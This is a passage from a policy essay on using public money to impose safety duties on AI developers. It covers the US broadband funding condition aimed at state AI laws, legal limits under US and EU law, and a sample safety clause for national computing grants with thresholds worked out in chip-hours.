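Other states kept regulating AI, and by June were doing so "increasingly", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). Illinois signed its frontier law in July. The amount of money at stake explains part of the difference. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, estimates that West Virginia's share of the threatened money is roughly $570 million, or about 2.8% of its annual budget. California's entire broadband allocation, including the part not under threat, is $1.86 billion, or about 0.6% of a state budget of around $320 billion. Party loyalty probably mattered too, since Louisiana and Missouri have Republican governors and legislatures. So far the condition has stopped modest bills in states that depend on the money but has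 not displaced any of the frontier laws.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, was due to issue the rule by 11 March 2026 but still has not. The agency's head then promised Congress guidance "this summer", but a notice on 3 September covered only a new round of network building. The pending guidance will have to specify which states are disqualified by their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators complained about the delay at the end of September.

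NTIA wants to know the cost of the new round first. States received their lists of eligible locations on 6 November (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). The notice allows up to 97 days to settle the lists, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval. If officials use all of it, the round will end in August 2027, and states could spend most of next year without knowing whether an AI law will cost them money. That uncertainty may suit the administration, because a rule that has not been issued is hard to challenge, and legislators in poorer states already act as if it were in force.

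### Proposals to attach frontier safety duties

President Joe Biden came closest to putting safety terms on help for data centres. His order of 14 January 2025 offered companies leases on Defense and Energy department land for very large AI data centres. In return, they had to bring clean power, follow security standards and accept arrangements for assessing the national-security implications of models developed on the sites. As landlord, the government would most naturally have responded to a breach by ending the lease, a serious threat to a developer with billions of dollars of equipment on the land. Trump revoked the order six months later and replaced it with one focused on building data centres quickly. The Energy Department still plans to use federal land, and has chosen sites that include Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory.

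Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "special compute zones" in 2024 and 2025. In these zones, the government would help developers with permits and power in exchange for stronger protection against theft and sabotage. These terms are narrower than Biden's because they mainly concern security. The penalty for breaking them would again be the loss of government help, which matters less once the data centre is running.

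*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, points out that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A public computing centre can therefore see a large training run on its machines, cut off a user and count the hours used. The paper suggests that governments could use these properties to steer computing towards beneficial work, including safety research. Cutting off access is quicker than recovering money, though it doesn't affect a model the user has already trained.

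Loans reach AI developers less directly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. An AI safety term in that loan would bind Constellation, which trains no frontier models. To bind Microsoft, the department would have had to make Constellation add the term to its power contract with Microsoft, which could have bought its power elsewhere.

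The Trump administration's order of June 2026 sets milder terms. Developers that give the government early access to their models can help choose which trusted partners also get early access, according to Linklaters. Developers have no duty to take part, so one that withdraws loses only that role.

### Objections and replies

A developer that spends more than $100 billion a year can ignore a grant. Supporters of safety conditions reply that such a company is short of electricity and time, and that governments control much of both. For example, if a data centre would earn $5 billion a year, opening it six months earlier would bring in an extra $2.5 billion, far more than a $20 million safety test would cost. This is a good argument where federal land or a federal permit is the fastest route, but it fails where a state or a Gulf government offers a site just as quickly without requiring the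 test.

Critics also say that such terms would put companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. This objection applies less to a condition than to a law, because a company can refuse the help if it finds the terms too burdensome. It could still lose ground to a domestic competitor that accepted, or to a foreign one with unconditional subsidies. China does impose duties on companies that release AI systems to the public, but these mostly concern content.

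The shortage of testers is the most practical problem. Mazzucato and Rodrik argue that an agency needs both independence from the firms it supports and enough contact with them to understand their work. Few public bodies have both in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute comes close, but the American testing body has a much smaller budget. Experience with cybersecurity checks on defence suppliers suggests starting with a few large recipients instead of every grant-holder, and making sure that testing delays do not block careful companies.

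Governments can also attach too many conditions to a grant. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for childcare plans, the journalist Ezra Klein complained of "everything-bagel liberalism", meaning that officials pile so many goals onto a project that none of them gets done. Mazzucato and Rodrik accept that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation, and recommend setting a clear goal while leaving the method open, as NASA did with the Moon landing. In a Harvard Kennedy School series on the subject, Reid describes menus that let a firm choose among several ways to comply, though there is little evidence yet on how well they work. The childcare terms did not deter companies. The most advanced chipmakers alone asked for more than $70 billion, and the department planned to give them about $28 billion. A start-up that wants £50,000 of computing time might react differently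 from firms seeking billions.

Another objection to such terms is political, because they may not last as long as a data centre takes to build. Biden used federal help to ask for safety in his order, and the next president used it to ask for fewer rules in the broadband order.

### Limits in American law

The Constitution limits the conditions that Congress can put on money for states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed drinking under 21. Conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the funding, respect the rest of the Constitution and not be coercive. In 2012 the Court found a condition coercive for the first time. Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which was worth more than 10% of a typical state's budget.

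McGrail thinks the broadband condition would probably survive the coercion test, because even the most exposed states stand to lose only 2% to 3% of a year's spending. The stronger objection is that Congress never authorised it. The broadband law fixes each state's share by formula and lists what the money can buy, and it does not mention AI. The administration argues that AI increases demand for fast networks, so laws that burden AI undermine the programme. McGrail points out that the same argument would let officials withhold broadband money over a state's cryptocurrency rules. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with an interest in the outcome, but concedes that the states face a serious obstacle. The law sends disputes to a single court and requires it to uphold the agency's decisions unless there was fraud or similar misconduct.

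In a related case in June 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the government's attempt to make transport grants depend on states' help with immigration enforcement.

Companies and charities have a different protection. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its programme pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. A duty to test the model that a grant paid for should therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge. A duty to publish a safety framework for everything the company makes would be easier to challenge, especially if no statute required it.

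### Limits in European law

Under EU state aid law, national governments generally may not give a company an advantage that distorts trade between member states unless the Commission approves it or a standard exemption covers it. Support of up to €300,000 per company over three years does not need approval. Money that the EU manages itself is not state aid, so the rules affect the national share of a supercomputer more than the EU's share.

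EU state-aid law gives governments wide latitude to attach safety terms to subsidies. During the pandemic, the Commission's temporary rules barred companies that sold shares to the state from paying dividends until the state had sold its stake, a condition that covered the whole company. In its 2020 ruling on Britain's Hinkley Point nuclear plant, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental law. The same reasoning could stop a government from subsidising a model that violates the AI Act.

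EU state aid rules mainly forbid favouritism. A member state cannot usually require a recipient to have its headquarters there, use only domestic products, or keep its research results within the country. A German computing grant that accepted safety tests only from German laboratories would be open to legal challenge, while one that accepted tests from any competent laboratory in the EU should be allowed. For up to ten years, the Commission can order a government to recover misused aid with interest, which makes the threat of recovery more credible than it is under many grant contracts.

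### A sample condition for a public computing grant

The following term would suit a national computing service that works with an AI safety institute. A chip-hour is one hour on one advanced AI chip.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The recipient uses at least 500,000 chip-hours in a year to train or modify a general-purpose model, or uses any amount to modify a model that the institute has listed as highly capable. |
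| Duty | Before training, the recipient publishes a plan that names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the results that would stop a release. It gives the institute access to the model 30 days before anyone outside the project can use or download it. It reports serious incidents within 72 hours, including those in internal testing. |
| Check | The computing centre sends the funder its usage records every month. The institute may run its own tests. If it raises no written concern within 30 days, the recipient may release the model. |
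| Clawback | A recipient that withholds access, releases a model that fails its own plan or conceals an incident loses its remaining hours and repays the market price of the hours it used, with interest. An independent panel hears appeals. The duties cover later versions of the model for three years. |

The trigger is easiest to understand in the units that lawmakers use. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs

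4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸

operations in an hour, so 500,000 chip-hours amount to about 7 × 10²³. That is above the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model (10²³) and far below its line for systemic risk (10²⁵). The second trigger is necessary because a small team can remove the safeguards from a strong open-weight model with very little computing.

At £2 per chip-hour, a recipient at the threshold would owe £1 million after a breach. If the plan and tests cost £100,000, complying is cheaper than the expected penalty once the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. An early release is public, so discovery is almost certain. An incident inside the company is much easier to hide, and the reporting duty would depend on staff willing to speak up.

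The condition would not affect most university projects, which use far fewer hours. It would apply to the start-ups that governments back as national champions. India gave Sarvam, a company that builds models for Indian languages, 4,096 advanced chips for six months. Running constantly, they would supply about 18 million chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The condition would also have applied to the four winners of a 2024 EU competition, who shared 8 million hours.

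A term like this one would not affect OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, because they do not train their models on public machines, but it could affect small companies that later become large. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, when it released its first model in September 2023. Under such a term, it would have had to write a safety plan while it still needed the machine. But the duties would have covered only that model and its later versions, so Mistral could have avoided them by training its next model from scratch on chips it paid for itself.
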